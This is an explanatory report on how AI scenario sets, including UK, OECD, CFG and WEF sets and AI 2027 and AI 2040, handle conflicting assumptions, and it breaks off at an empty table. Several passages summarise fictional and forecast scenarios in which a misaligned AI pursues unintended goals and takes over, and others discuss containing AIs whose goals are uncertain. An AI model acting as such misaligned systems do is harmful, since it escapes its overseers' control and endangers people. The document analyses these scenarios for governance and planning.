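# Scenario planning for AI futures: how scenario sets handle conflicting assumptions and values

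## What a scenario set is and the ways its parts can conflict

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write several contrasting accounts of how events could unfold, then ask how a decision would turn out in each. The method developed in military and business planning, and climate researchers later adopted it. Governments and institutes now use it to think about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve, who will control it, and what it will do to jobs.

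A scenario is a coherent account of how things could develop, presented as possible but not necessarily likely. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a US report on climate research, a scenario describes potential future conditions to help people make decisions under uncertainty. A scenario set is a group of scenarios, usually three to ten, designed for use together.

An uncertainty is a factor that matters to the outcome and could go more than one way. An axis is the scale on which planners score one uncertainty, with a description at each end. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how far it displaces workers, and how far nations cooperate. On labour displacement, 1 means that AI mostly helps workers and creates many new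 roles, and 5 means that it mostly replaces them. The ends are relative to the present, so even a 1 on capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026. Each scenario in this set consists of six scores and a story of how they could come about together.

*The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) retells the standard account of how scenario planning developed. In that account, Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1950s at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, where he wrote out hypothetical sequences of events around nuclear war. The oil company Shell had made scenarios a firm part of its planning by 1972, and two 1985 articles by Pierre Wack, who worked on Shell's scenarios, made it the model that other companies tried to copy.

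### Forecasts, plans and the three types of scenario

A scenario describes a possible future, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, which events can count against. The Government Office for Science, for example, gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios and expects the real future to mix elements of several.

A plan also differs from a scenario, because it sets out what somebody intends to do. The office deliberately keeps the British government's plans out of its scenarios so that officials can test a proposed policy against each one. Such scenarios are "policy-off", meaning that their writers assume the government using them adopts no new policy.

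The line between scenarios and forecasts blurs in the research literature, where the usual classification comes from Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*. They sort scenarios by what the user needs to know:

- Predictive scenarios answer the question "What will happen?"
- Exploratory scenarios answer "What can happen?"
- Normative scenarios answer "How can we reach a particular target?"

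FoAM's *scenario methods*, a set of online notes, lists two subtypes for each type. Predictive scenarios are either plain forecasts or "what if" scenarios, which trace what follows if a specified event occurs, such as a ban on AI chip exports. Exploratory scenarios are "external" when they cover only what the user cannot control, and "strategic" when they also cover what the user might do. Normative scenarios are "preserving" if small changes to present arrangements would reach the target, and "transforming" if those arrangements stand in the way.

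The British set is exploratory and mostly external. But the office also recommends that officials use it for backcasting, which means choosing a preferred future for 2030 and working backwards to the steps that lead there. This uses exploratory scenarios for a normative exercise. A scenario's type therefore depends partly on the question the reader wants to answer, and a reader who uses an exploratory set to answer "What will happen?" will misread it, even if it includes disclaimers.

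### Whether scenario planning has a theory

Researchers have complained for decades that there is no agreed definition of a scenario. To test this, Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, searched the planning literature back to 1967 for statements beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are". They found 405, discarded those that did not define anything, and counted the words in the remaining 77 definitions. "Future" appeared 85 times. Of 378 uses of common terms, 45% concerned the future and the outside world, 34% the scenario's quality as a possible, consistent story, and 21% its place in a set of differing alternatives. They concluded that researchers share a working definition and should stop claiming that there is none.

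That is a fair reading of the vocabulary, but the vocabulary is weaker evidence about meaning. Two planners can both write "plausible" in a definition and still disagree about whether a sudden take-off in AI capability is plausible. The definitions also come mainly from one school, intuitive logics, in which groups reason through causes together in workshops. In *Response to Spaniol and Rowland*, Chermack (2019) answered their claims about definitions, theory and methods.

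Outside that school, people use scenarios for varied purposes. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 computer science papers that use scenarios to explore emerging technology. Some researchers wanted to anticipate threats, as a government planner might. Others wanted to learn what people need and value, or to give marginalised groups a way to imagine technology for themselves.

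Researchers agree much less on theory than on definitions. In *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, Spaniol and Rowland trace the problem to two criticisms. Antonio Martelli called the field's methods chaotic in 2001, and Thomas Chermack called the state of its theory "dismal" in 2002. Spaniol and Rowland quote extensively from later papers to show that researchers repeat the complaint in their introductions, then add another theory (complexity, evolution, aesthetics, Zen) or classification without discarding any earlier ones.

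They describe two possible responses and don't choose between them. The field could drop the complaint and treat its many theories as a strength, or it could accept the complaint, stop adding theories and start testing the ones it has. Testing looks more useful for anyone who has to rely on a scenario set, for reasons that appear in their own survey of the literature. Martelli pointed out that clients own most scenario studies, so outsiders cannot check the work. Other critics objected that the evidence of success comes largely from practitioners, who have an interest in finding it. The AI sets of 2025 and 2026 are public, which eases the problem Martelli raised but not the practitioners' conflict of interest.

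There is also no general rule for telling a useful conflict in a scenario set from a mistake, because there is no agreed theory. Readers have to judge by the set's purpose and the rules its makers adopted.

### AI scenario sets of 2025 and 2026

The current sets differ in what they vary. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), varies whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), varies whether automated research speeds AI up or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. It has five core scenarios with two endings each, and CFG borrowed ideas for building them from RAND, Shell and the pathways that climate researchers use.

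The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) summarises four futures for jobs, which the Forum created by combining different levels of AI progress and workforce readiness. AI 2027, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is one detailed story with two endings. AI 2040 came out in July 2026.

| Maker | Date | Scenarios | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
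| UK Government Office for Science | June 2026 | 5 | Give all departments a common baseline for developing and testing policy |
| OECD | February 2026 | 4 | Give a baseline for analysing AI progress to 2030 and its effects |
| CFG | July 2025 | 5, with 10 endings | Help policymakers test policies against a range of futures |
| World Economic Forum | January 2026 | 4 | Help leaders with corporate strategy and investment |
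| AI Futures Project (AI 2027) | April 2025 | 1, with 2 endings | Describe in concrete detail how superhuman AI could arrive |

### Four kinds of conflict

Scenarios in a set are supposed to contradict one another. In two of the British scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI reaches the same capability score, 3 out of 5, and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment holds steady, while in Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles and unemployment rises to recession levels. If both scenarios are plausible, a forecast of AI capability would not be enough for an official to plan employment policy.

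Scenarios can also differ on assumptions that the scores don't cover. In Transformation Economy, mass displacement cuts wages, people spend less, and the lost demand cancels almost all the growth that AI was expected to bring. In Take-Off, displacement is worse, but the economy booms because investment and spending on luxury goods replace the lost demand. Both stories are defensible, but they differ on whether spending by the rich makes up for everyone else's lost wages. That is not one of the six uncertainties, so someone who compares only the scores will miss it.

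Contradiction inside a single scenario is a fault. An example would be a future in which AI has replaced most office workers although hardly any firm uses it. If the assumptions cannot all hold at once, a policy's success or failure in that scenario tells nobody anything. The Government Office for Science screened out incoherent combinations when it first built its set, though small slips get through: the heading in Augmented Growth gives global cooperation a 5, while the written description of its chart puts the score at around 4. (A team that copied scores into a spreadsheet would get different numbers depending on where it looked.)

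Some apparent contradictions go away on a closer reading. In Transformation Economy, productivity rises dramatically but growth is weak because demand is lacking and profits flow abroad. The test is whether the writers supply a believable mechanism for such a combination.

A scenario can be coherent and still break the rules of its own set. The British scenarios leave out any policy intervention by the British government. Yet in Augmented Growth, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed shared safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries, so it would have had to sign the agreement, even if the agreement is treated as part of the background and not as a British policy. An official who wants to know what joining such an agreement would achieve can't use Augmented Growth as the baseline, because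 the scenario already includes the agreement.

The remaining kind of conflict is between the values of the people who make or use a set. When the Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023, it decided to leave out any that were "largely benign or favourable" (*AI 2030 Scenarios Report*). For its 2026 set, it used largely the same method but added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Evidence about AI can't settle which choice was right, because that depends on whether a set should mainly warn readers or show them both good and bad outcomes.

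Users judge a scenario by their own values. Take-Off combines growth on the scale of the post-war boom with unemployment above recession levels. A finance ministry and a trade union could accept every statement in it and still disagree about how bad it is. They could also work through it together, which would make it what sociologists call a boundary object, something that different groups share but understand differently. The office seems to expect such disagreement, since it asks officials in its guidance which scenario is best for their own objective and whether people elsewhere would prefer a different future.

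Writers disagree about whether values enter all scenarios or only normative ones. Philippe Durance and Michel Godet, quoted by Spaniol and Rowland, called exploratory scenarios "devoid of human values". Cynthia Selin, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, wrote that scenarios are "always selective and political". The British case supports Selin's view, because both of the office's sets are exploratory, yet the choice of futures for each depended partly on a judgement about what readers ought to see.

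### A premise that every scenario shares

A scenario set can have too little conflict as well as too much of the wrong kind. If every scenario depends on the same unstated premise and that premise is false, a policy can succeed in all of them and still fail in the world. Comparing the scenarios would not reveal the problem, because they all share the premise.

The Government Office for Science generally assumed that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. It deserves credit for stating this assumption, and it acknowledges that law, culture, organisational habits or limited access could break the link. In the three scenarios where capability scores 3 or higher, adoption scores 4 or 5. A department that tests a policy against all five scenarios therefore doesn't test it against a future in which AI can do most remote work but employers mostly don't use it.

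The usual worry about whole sets is that they are too timid. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) describes two common problems: every scenario stays close to business as usual, or the set mixes cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. AI sets may instead lean towards large changes. CFG says there is no business-as-usual scenario, because even wide use of existing AI would change work and culture. This premise about the world could well be true, but a set built on it cannot test it.

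Reading a second set alongside the first is an easy way to find such premises. In the slowest British scenarios, AI progress slows only after 2028, and systems still end up well ahead of those of 2026. The OECD paper treats an outright stall before 2030 as plausible. An official who had only the British set would have no reason to ask how a stall would affect a policy.

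## One detailed story or several contrasting ones

Anyone who plans with scenarios has to decide early whether to write one future in great detail or several in less. This choice affects how they handle disputed assumptions, because a single story must use one answer to each dispute, while a set can include opposite answers in different scenarios. The AI Futures Project has put most of its effort into single stories. AI 2027 is a forecast, and AI 2040: Plan A describes what governments should do instead.

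### How AI 2027 works

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it trains AI systems to do AI research. Each generation speeds up work on the next. By mid-2027 OpenBrain has automated most of its research and makes progress about ten times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. Its next system, Agent-4, raises that to fifty times. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually everything, arrives by the end of the year.

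The story splits when OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, loses control of its systems, and humanity dies. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts Agent-4 down, builds systems whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control, but this leaves a very small group in charge of superintelligence.

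In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They wrote the race ending first and later added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from similar premises, without recommending it. Supplements give the supporting forecasts for computing power, the date when AI can automate coding, the pace of progress after that, the goals AIs might acquire, and security.

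AI 2027 has two endings, like a small scenario set, but they share every assumption up to one company's decision. In both, automated research speeds up progress fifty-fold, so a reader who doubts that this is possible will find no branch in which it doesn't happen.

By publication, every author's median date for human-level AI was later than the year in the title. When the writing began, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave roughly even odds to such rapid progress by 2027, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to both stories. By the end his median was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the site explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, not their median.

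The modelling behind those dates also drew criticism from the blogger titotal, who in June 2025 attacked the forecast of when AI could automate coding. The forecast extrapolates the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.4 months and the third about 4.9. Infinitely many doublings then take only five years in total, so the curve reaches tasks of unlimited length within that time, whether AI starts from one-minute or one-day tasks. Titotal saw too little evidence for assuming such a curve.

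Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted some corrections but defended the general shape. He argued that an AI that can do whatever a person can do has no longest task, so the measure must become infinite at some point. This is a reason to expect some upward bend, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins, which the forecast date depends on. Provenance Brief's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that the group significantly upgraded its models in December 2025. The group could not update the story as easily, because every event in it depends on the timing of earlier events.

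Other critics objected to the endings. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligence, says that the race is the only realistic path and that the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports the complaint that AI 2027 offered readers no practical way forward, because everyone dies in one ending and the other is a last-minute rescue. AI 2027's authors had never presented the slowdown as advice, and they answered the critics more fully by writing another story.

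### What AI 2040 recommends and assumes

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what they think should happen, "*not* what *will* happen". In their story, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Both countries declare their AI chips, let in each other's inspectors and stop training new models while they fit monitoring equipment. Research restarts in 2030, almost all of it in public view. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and the countries pause again, using those systems to work out how to make AI trustworthy before anyone builds something smarter.

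The AI Futures Project says on the scenario's website that the adoption of Plan A is a recommendation, while the effects that follow are predictions. The site also sketches four alternatives for the United States: sabotage China's programme (Plan B), let the leading company spend part of its lead on safety (Plan C), race at full speed (Plan D), or shut frontier development down (Plan S). Hamamoto reports that, in a supplement, five of the authors put the chance of Plan A at between 3% and 15% and the chance of Plan D at between 25% and 50%.

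The main text and its supplements rest Plan A on these assumptions:

- Superintelligence is close. Without a deal, AI automates AI research in 2030 and superintelligence follows about a year later. (The launch announcement dates superintelligence itself to 2030, while the Plan D timeline puts it in early 2031.)
- The American government makes good decisions. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both stories, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this is true "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to follow its incentives. China accepts because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.
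- Inspectors can find nearly all the chips. Alexander gives the team's estimate as 98.5%, and its calculations suggest that a cheat would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the rest.
- Guarded data centres can contain AIs as capable as top human experts, even if nobody can be sure of the AIs' goals. Alexander accepts that the same precautions would fail against superintelligence.
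- The deal would eventually break down. This is why the authors prefer a slow advance to a permanent halt, which they fear would collapse with less safety research done.
- AI and robots replace human labour very quickly. Their share of all work, weighted by economic value, rises from about 20% in 2032 to about 85% in 2035, and in 2032 alone the economy grows by about 50%.

In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau points to another assumption, that slower growth in capability helps people solve alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend). If researchers make no more progress on alignment in ten years than in one, most of the benefit of the delay disappears.

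### What detail finds

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project published in October 2025 while writing AI 2040, argues for single stories on the grounds that vagueness hides a plan's faults. It asks anyone proposing a policy to write out a plausible future in which the policy succeeds. At each step, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. Someone who proposes to "beat China to superintelligence", for example, has to explain what America does with its lead in the month after it wins. Someone who proposes retraining displaced workers will have trouble naming jobs that AI won't soon be able to do as well.

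Their best example comes from their own drafting. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. When they reached that point in the story, they realised that neither side could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their policy priorities as a result. A score for international cooperation would not have shown that work on the inspectors' equipment has to begin years before the agreement starts.

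Detail also gives critics something specific to examine. In one episode of AI 2040, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until China gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement contains no procedure for settling such disputes, even though each side can destroy the other's data centres. It is unclear whether either country would sign such a treaty. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and would gladly adopt a better arrangement if someone proposed one. The reply doesn't fill the gap, but readers wouldn't have seen the gap at all in a policy paper that called for "international oversight".

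A detailed story is much worse at testing its own premises. Andy Masley, an early reviewer quoted by thezvi, was agnostic about several of the main assumptions, including very rapid progress and AI's ability to replace human labour. Given those assumptions, he was surprised by how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions. His reaction is good evidence that the story is internally consistent, but it doesn't support the assumptions themselves. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, finds another untested premise, the political one that the deal will last from 2029 to 2040. Verification doesn't give either country a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change.

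Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, objects to the story form itself. He argues that stories fix some assumptions in place, so readers have to reason inside the author's framework, and that the amount of detail can make the whole seem more coherent than it is. He also thinks it is easy to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI 2040 team answers that this is very difficult, because ideas they liked kept turning out to be inconsistent with other parts of the plan. Both claims can be true, because consistency rules out many stories but still leaves the author to choose among plenty of coherent ones with different endings.

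### What a set leaves open

The AI Futures Project concedes several of these points. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* names anchoring as perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario, because people become attached to one path and neglect others, although even a best guess may be unlikely. A story also doesn't show which parts its writers are sure about. If they think there is a 38% chance that the United States nationalises AI, the plot must still either include it or leave it out. The project also accepts that imagining an event in detail can make it seem more likely. Evidence on how vivid stories affect people's estimates comes later in the report.

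The same uncertainty is also a reason to use several scenarios. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from a programme at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions, so strategists should judge a strategy across several plausible futures. A plan that works only if superintelligence arrives around 2030 may still be worth having, but its supporters should know about that condition, which they can't learn from a single story set in 2030.

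The Take-Off and Transformation Economy scenarios in the British set differ on whether spending by the rich makes up for lost wages, so an official can test a tax policy under both without waiting for economists to agree. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a separate section on assumptions for each scenario, so a reader who rejects a premise can see which scenarios depend on it.

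The plot of AI 2040 could not include similar disputes among its writers. Under Plan C, where the leading company slows down for a few months, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance that misaligned AI takes over at roughly 70%. Lifland and Romeo Dean put it at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Ryan Greenblatt at about 20%. But the Plan C chapter needs an ending, and it sends readers to the slowdown ending of AI 2027, in which people keep control of their AI. Larsen and Kokotajlo therefore think the chapter ends in the less likely way. Hamamoto found this spread of opinion by reading beyond the plot, while someone who reads only the story sees one outcome.

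The five plans in AI 2040 form a narrow set. They differ in what the American government and companies do, but the technology is much the same in all five, with AI on course to automate research around 2030. The comparison can help someone who accepts that premise choose between a treaty and a shutdown, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a treaty would be worthwhile if progress stalled.

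Scenario sets have a weakness too. Their writers can leave a dispute open by putting cooperation in one scenario and rivalry in another, without working out how either would come about. Larsen (2026) makes this criticism of policy proposals in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, arguing that most stay abstract so that they fit many possible worlds, and that nobody has examined their trade-offs in any of them. He wants a large collection of competing detailed scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive.

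That seems right, though it takes a lot of work. AI 2040 took most of a small organisation's time for a year. If a team can't write several stories in that much detail, where it should start depends on what it is trying to learn. A government that does not yet know which policies it needs should start with a set, because a single story will leave out most of the conditions under which its policies could fail. Someone with a specific proposal should write it out in detail first, since a plan that fails in a future its author chose is unlikely to do better in others. If the plan works there, the author can then change the premises.

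### When a forecast is followed by a recommendation

The same group published AI 2027, a forecast, and then AI 2040, a normative scenario, which invites readers to compare them. AI 2040 keeps much of AI 2027, including the beliefs that AI will automate AI research and that a race would probably end in disaster.

| Question | AI 2027 | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What do the authors call it? | A forecast | A recommendation, with predicted effects |
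| When does AI automate AI research if nobody intervenes? | 2027 | 2030 |
| How soon does superintelligence follow? | Within the year | About a year later |
| How do the United States and China behave? | They race | They race until 2029, then make a deal |
| Who has the most advanced AI? | One company, with a rival close behind | Dozens of companies in many countries |

The date moved from 2027 to 2030 partly because the second scenario follows a different author's forecast. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's even-odds date when the first project began, and 2030 was Larsen's when the second began. The team wanted its scenarios to cover more of its uncertainty. Kokotajlo still expects faster progress than the new story shows. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. The later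 date in the title does not mean the group has become much less worried about the near future.

The authors also changed how they judge the slowdown ending. They wrote it in 2025 as the hopeful branch, but on the front page of AI 2040 they summarise AI 2027 as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", which makes both endings bad. The events of the slowdown are the same, but the authors now judge it by who ends up with power as well as by whether people survive.

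Prediction and advice are harder to tell apart within AI 2040 itself. Officially, the deal is advice and its effects are predictions, but this division doesn't cover everything in the story. In 2032, Americans receive a dividend of $45,000 each, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200. The authors call the difference a concession to political reality and don't consider it fair, so the future they recommend includes something they don't want. The date in the title is also partly a storytelling decision. Alexander says that the AIs begin their rapid self-improvement soon after the 2040 handover "just for narrative flow", and that if they needed until 2100 to make it safe, people should let them take that long.

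Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of Plan A, called the result an optimistic forecast and complained that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. He recommended removing the dates. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi reports that many people had the same difficulty telling the two apart, but defends the dates because a story about the pace of change needs them. *Is it Actually a Deal?* finds it unclear whether the plan gives democracies influence over the agreement as a prediction or as a hope. These are attentive readers who chose to write about the plan. People who learned of it from a headline had less to go on, since Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced it as a "new warning".

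The first version of Hamamoto's guide contained this confusion, giving 42% as the team's estimated chance of success. The figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts Plan A. The chance that Plan A happens at all is estimated separately at 3% to 15%. Hamamoto later corrected the mistake.

In its response to Krier, the team says it wishes it had separated description from recommendation better, and that the difficulty is inherent in the format. It wrote a supplement called "Plan A Assumptions" partly to help. The supplement helps readers check particular claims, but the story is still the part most people will read, and even its order of events can mislead them. In AI 2040, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, but less than a month after publication the team wrote that it might be better to start with domestic regulation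 and expand from there.

Readers who want to know what the authors expect can start with Plan D, the race described in the appendix. All five authors who gave odds rated it the most likely of their plans.

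## Choosing the uncertainties and combining them

A team building a scenario set has to decide which uncertainties will vary between scenarios. Factors that are important but fairly certain become a background that all the scenarios share. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the report on the first British set, this background includes further improvement in the most capable models over the next few years and more disinformation made with AI. If planners treat an open question as settled, every scenario will give the same answer to it. Building an axis on something nearly certain means that half of the combinations will describe futures that hardly anyone needs to plan for.

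Scenario planners also have to limit the number of uncertainties. Each uncertainty with two possible outcomes doubles the number of combinations, so two give 4, five give 32 and nine give 512. Twenty-five would give more than 33 million.

### Four scenarios from two axes

The simplest method is a two-axis grid, which combines two uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, into four scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a typical example. One axis is AI advancement (the pace and scale of progress in AI's capability and autonomy), which is either exponential or incremental. The other is workforce readiness (the extent to which workers have the skills for an economy built around AI), which is either widespread or limited.

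| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI advancement | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Incremental AI advancement | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

The axes suit the audience. In the Forum's latest survey of chief strategy officers, 72% named the commercialisation of AI and other new technologies among the trends that would most affect their business over five years, and 24% named talent shortages and workforce changes.

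A grid is easy to remember, and it makes the writers consider combinations they might otherwise have skipped. In Stalled Progress, for example, job displacement rises even though AI progress is slow, because firms can't find enough workers with AI skills and automate routine work to fill the gaps.

A grid's weakness is that it hides what changes outside its two axes. AI advances equally fast in Supercharged Progress and The Age of Displacement, so the difference between them should come from workers' skills. But the scenarios also differ in how much AI suppliers compete. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI cheap, while in The Age of Displacement a handful of companies control the leading models and set the price of automation. An executive who compares the two could credit training programmes with benefits that come from competition among suppliers. A shortage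 of skilled workers might conceivably strengthen the largest suppliers, but that claim needs its own argument.

Adding market structure as a third axis would produce eight scenarios, and a fourth axis would produce sixteen. Teams that want to use more than two uncertainties therefore need a way to discard most of the combinations.

### Listing every combination and cutting the list

Planners who use morphological analysis list every combination of outcomes, then remove those that are impossible or that they exclude for other reasons. A two-axis grid is the smallest version of this, and planners usually keep all of its combinations.

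A scenario team doesn't have to judge every combination of outcomes separately, because it can test outcomes in pairs. Suppose a team has five uncertainties with two outcomes each, and decides that one outcome of the first cannot occur with one outcome of the second. That rules out the 8 of the 32 combinations that include both. Testing all the pairs takes 40 judgements. With nine uncertainties it takes 144, and each impossible pair rules out 128 of the 512 combinations. In both cases, ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the possible futures, so the team should be fairly sure that the pair is impossible.

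The Government Office for Science combined this method with workshops, and more than 70 experts took part in these and later reviews. It listed 27 smaller uncertainties from desk research and the workshops, then grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Capability included how autonomous AI becomes, whether it can improve itself and how well it understands the physical world.

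The office then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of the five uncertainties. For geopolitics, one outcome was that countries share resources and align their regulations, with less conflict. The other was that they withhold resources, their regulations diverge and conflict increases. The office called these pairs an "unrealistically binary simplification", but needed them to keep the number of combinations manageable. It restored the detail when it wrote the scenarios, so a finished scenario could fall between the extremes.

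Testing each outcome against every other reduced the 32 combinations to 13. Experts then voted to help the office find five that were diverse and interesting enough to use. Voting draws on many people's knowledge quickly, but it is poorly suited to choosing a diverse set, because people vote for individual scenarios and diversity depends on how the scenarios differ from one another. None of the five finished scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 on global cooperation, so the set had no example of close cooperation, even though that was one end of an axis. This may have resulted from the vote or from the office's decision to leave out favourable futures.

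For its 2026 set, the Government Office for Science kept the same uncertainties but adjusted them slightly after peer review. It moved constraints, such as shortages of computing power, from the access axis to capability, which they affect more directly. It also split labour displacement from adoption, so that a single score no longer covered both how widely people use AI and what happens to jobs. This made six axes, which would give 64 combinations if each had only two outcomes.

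Separating adoption from displacement was a clear improvement, because the scores can now show that firms keep their staff in Augmented Growth and replace them in Transformation Economy. But almost all of the benefit comes from Augmented Growth, because the adoption and displacement scores are within a point of each other in the other four scenarios.

### Choosing factors by cause and effect

The Centre for Future Generations also used morphological analysis, because the method can handle more than two dimensions. The Centre began with 25 factors, which it calls parameters. It chose only factors where a change would alter major decisions about AI investment, international agreements or safety research.

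The centre cut the 25 parameters to nine with a test of causal independence, which places each parameter on a chain of cause and effect. "Upstream" parameters, near the start of the chain, matter mainly because they change something further along. "Downstream" parameters, near the end, mostly follow from what came earlier. The centre kept parameters from the middle of the chain and chose ones that depend on each other as little as possible, so that each would add variation of its own.

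Four of the nine uncertainties concern the technology: whether AI agents can do economically useful work, whether AI automates AI research, whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse, and whether alignment still works once AI is too capable for people to check. The other five concern who has AI and how they behave: whether America's lead over China is narrow, whether one developer is clearly ahead, whether anyone can download powerful models, whether the rivalry between America and China escalates, and whether countries sign a binding safety agreement.

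The centre set aside some parameters as upstream, including a public backlash, a global economic crisis, a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off the supply of AI chips, and the 2024 American presidential election, which was decided while the project was under way. In its view, a backlash matters because it makes a safety agreement more likely and could stop companies from building larger models. The downstream parameters are more than a billion people using AI every week, a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment because of AI, and AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence. The published lists include only 22 of the original 25 parameters.

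Upstream events can still appear in the stories as causes. In an ending called Hot War, for example, an invasion of Taiwan disrupts supply chains. But leaving these events out of the combinations is a drawback, because one upstream event can change several parameters together. The centre notes that losing Taiwanese chips could start an economic crisis, slow the growth of computing power and make an arms race more likely. Someone who varies the nine parameters one by one won't see that these changes would probably happen together.

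The Centre for Future Generations set aside job losses as downstream because they largely depend on how autonomous AI becomes, but the British office made labour displacement an axis. In two of the British scenarios, equally capable AI has opposite effects on employment. These choices of method reflect different beliefs about the economy. If job losses follow from what AI can do, one of those two scenarios is implausible. The British choice seems safer for a set that employment officials will use, since law, cost and management decisions also affect whether a firm replaces people. The centre's set is mainly about governing the most advanced AI, so it loses less by treating employment as a consequence.

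With nine parameters chosen, the centre built its scenarios in four steps:

1. It turned each parameter into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. AI research counts as automated, for instance, if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast.
2. It listed all 512 combinations of answers.
3. It discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, working with pairs and triplets of answers.
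4. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories.

To group the answers into scenarios, the centre started with futures it thought policymakers had to see. One was an escalating contest in which AI research is automated, America is only just ahead of China and no treaty exists. The centre then asked whether changing another answer, such as whether anyone can download powerful models, would make a real difference to decisions. If not, it did not make that version a separate scenario.

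The cuts in the third step show that the nine parameters are not fully independent. If they were, almost any combination of answers would make sense. The centre assumes, for example, that an arms race won't happen unless AI research is automated. Some dependence is unavoidable, but it means the centre had fewer than 512 different futures to choose from.

Twenty experts from outside industry then reviewed the stories, which led to further changes. The first drafts assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, cautious stand-off was as likely to matter, so the centre wrote an ending for each. None of the nine questions distinguishes between those two endings, and no one could derive the published set of five scenarios and ten endings from the 512 combinations alone. The procedure gave the centre many possibilities to start from, and its staff and reviewers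 decided which to keep.

### One question with four answers

Hobbs and colleagues based their four scenarios for the OECD on a single uncertainty, how far AI will have progressed by 2030. Each scenario assumes a different level of progress.

Hobbs and colleagues describe each answer with the OECD's nine capability indicators, which include language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation. Each indicator runs from level 1 to level 5, where 5 is roughly human-level, and the best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine. These levels could combine in almost two million ways. To avoid this, they assume that the nine abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another.

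That assumption could easily be wrong, so each scenario has two variants. In Forgetful AI, a variant of Progress Continues, memory and learning lag behind other abilities. AI can still carry out long tasks and do useful creative work, but it tends to fail when it has to learn something lasting that wasn't in its training data. The writers can test a shared premise this way by changing only a few scores and a paragraph of story.

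Like the AI 2027 forecast, the paper also extrapolates the length of task that AI can complete, here with a success rate of 50%. The figures for software engineering in mid-2030 are:

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Length of software task |
|---|---|---|
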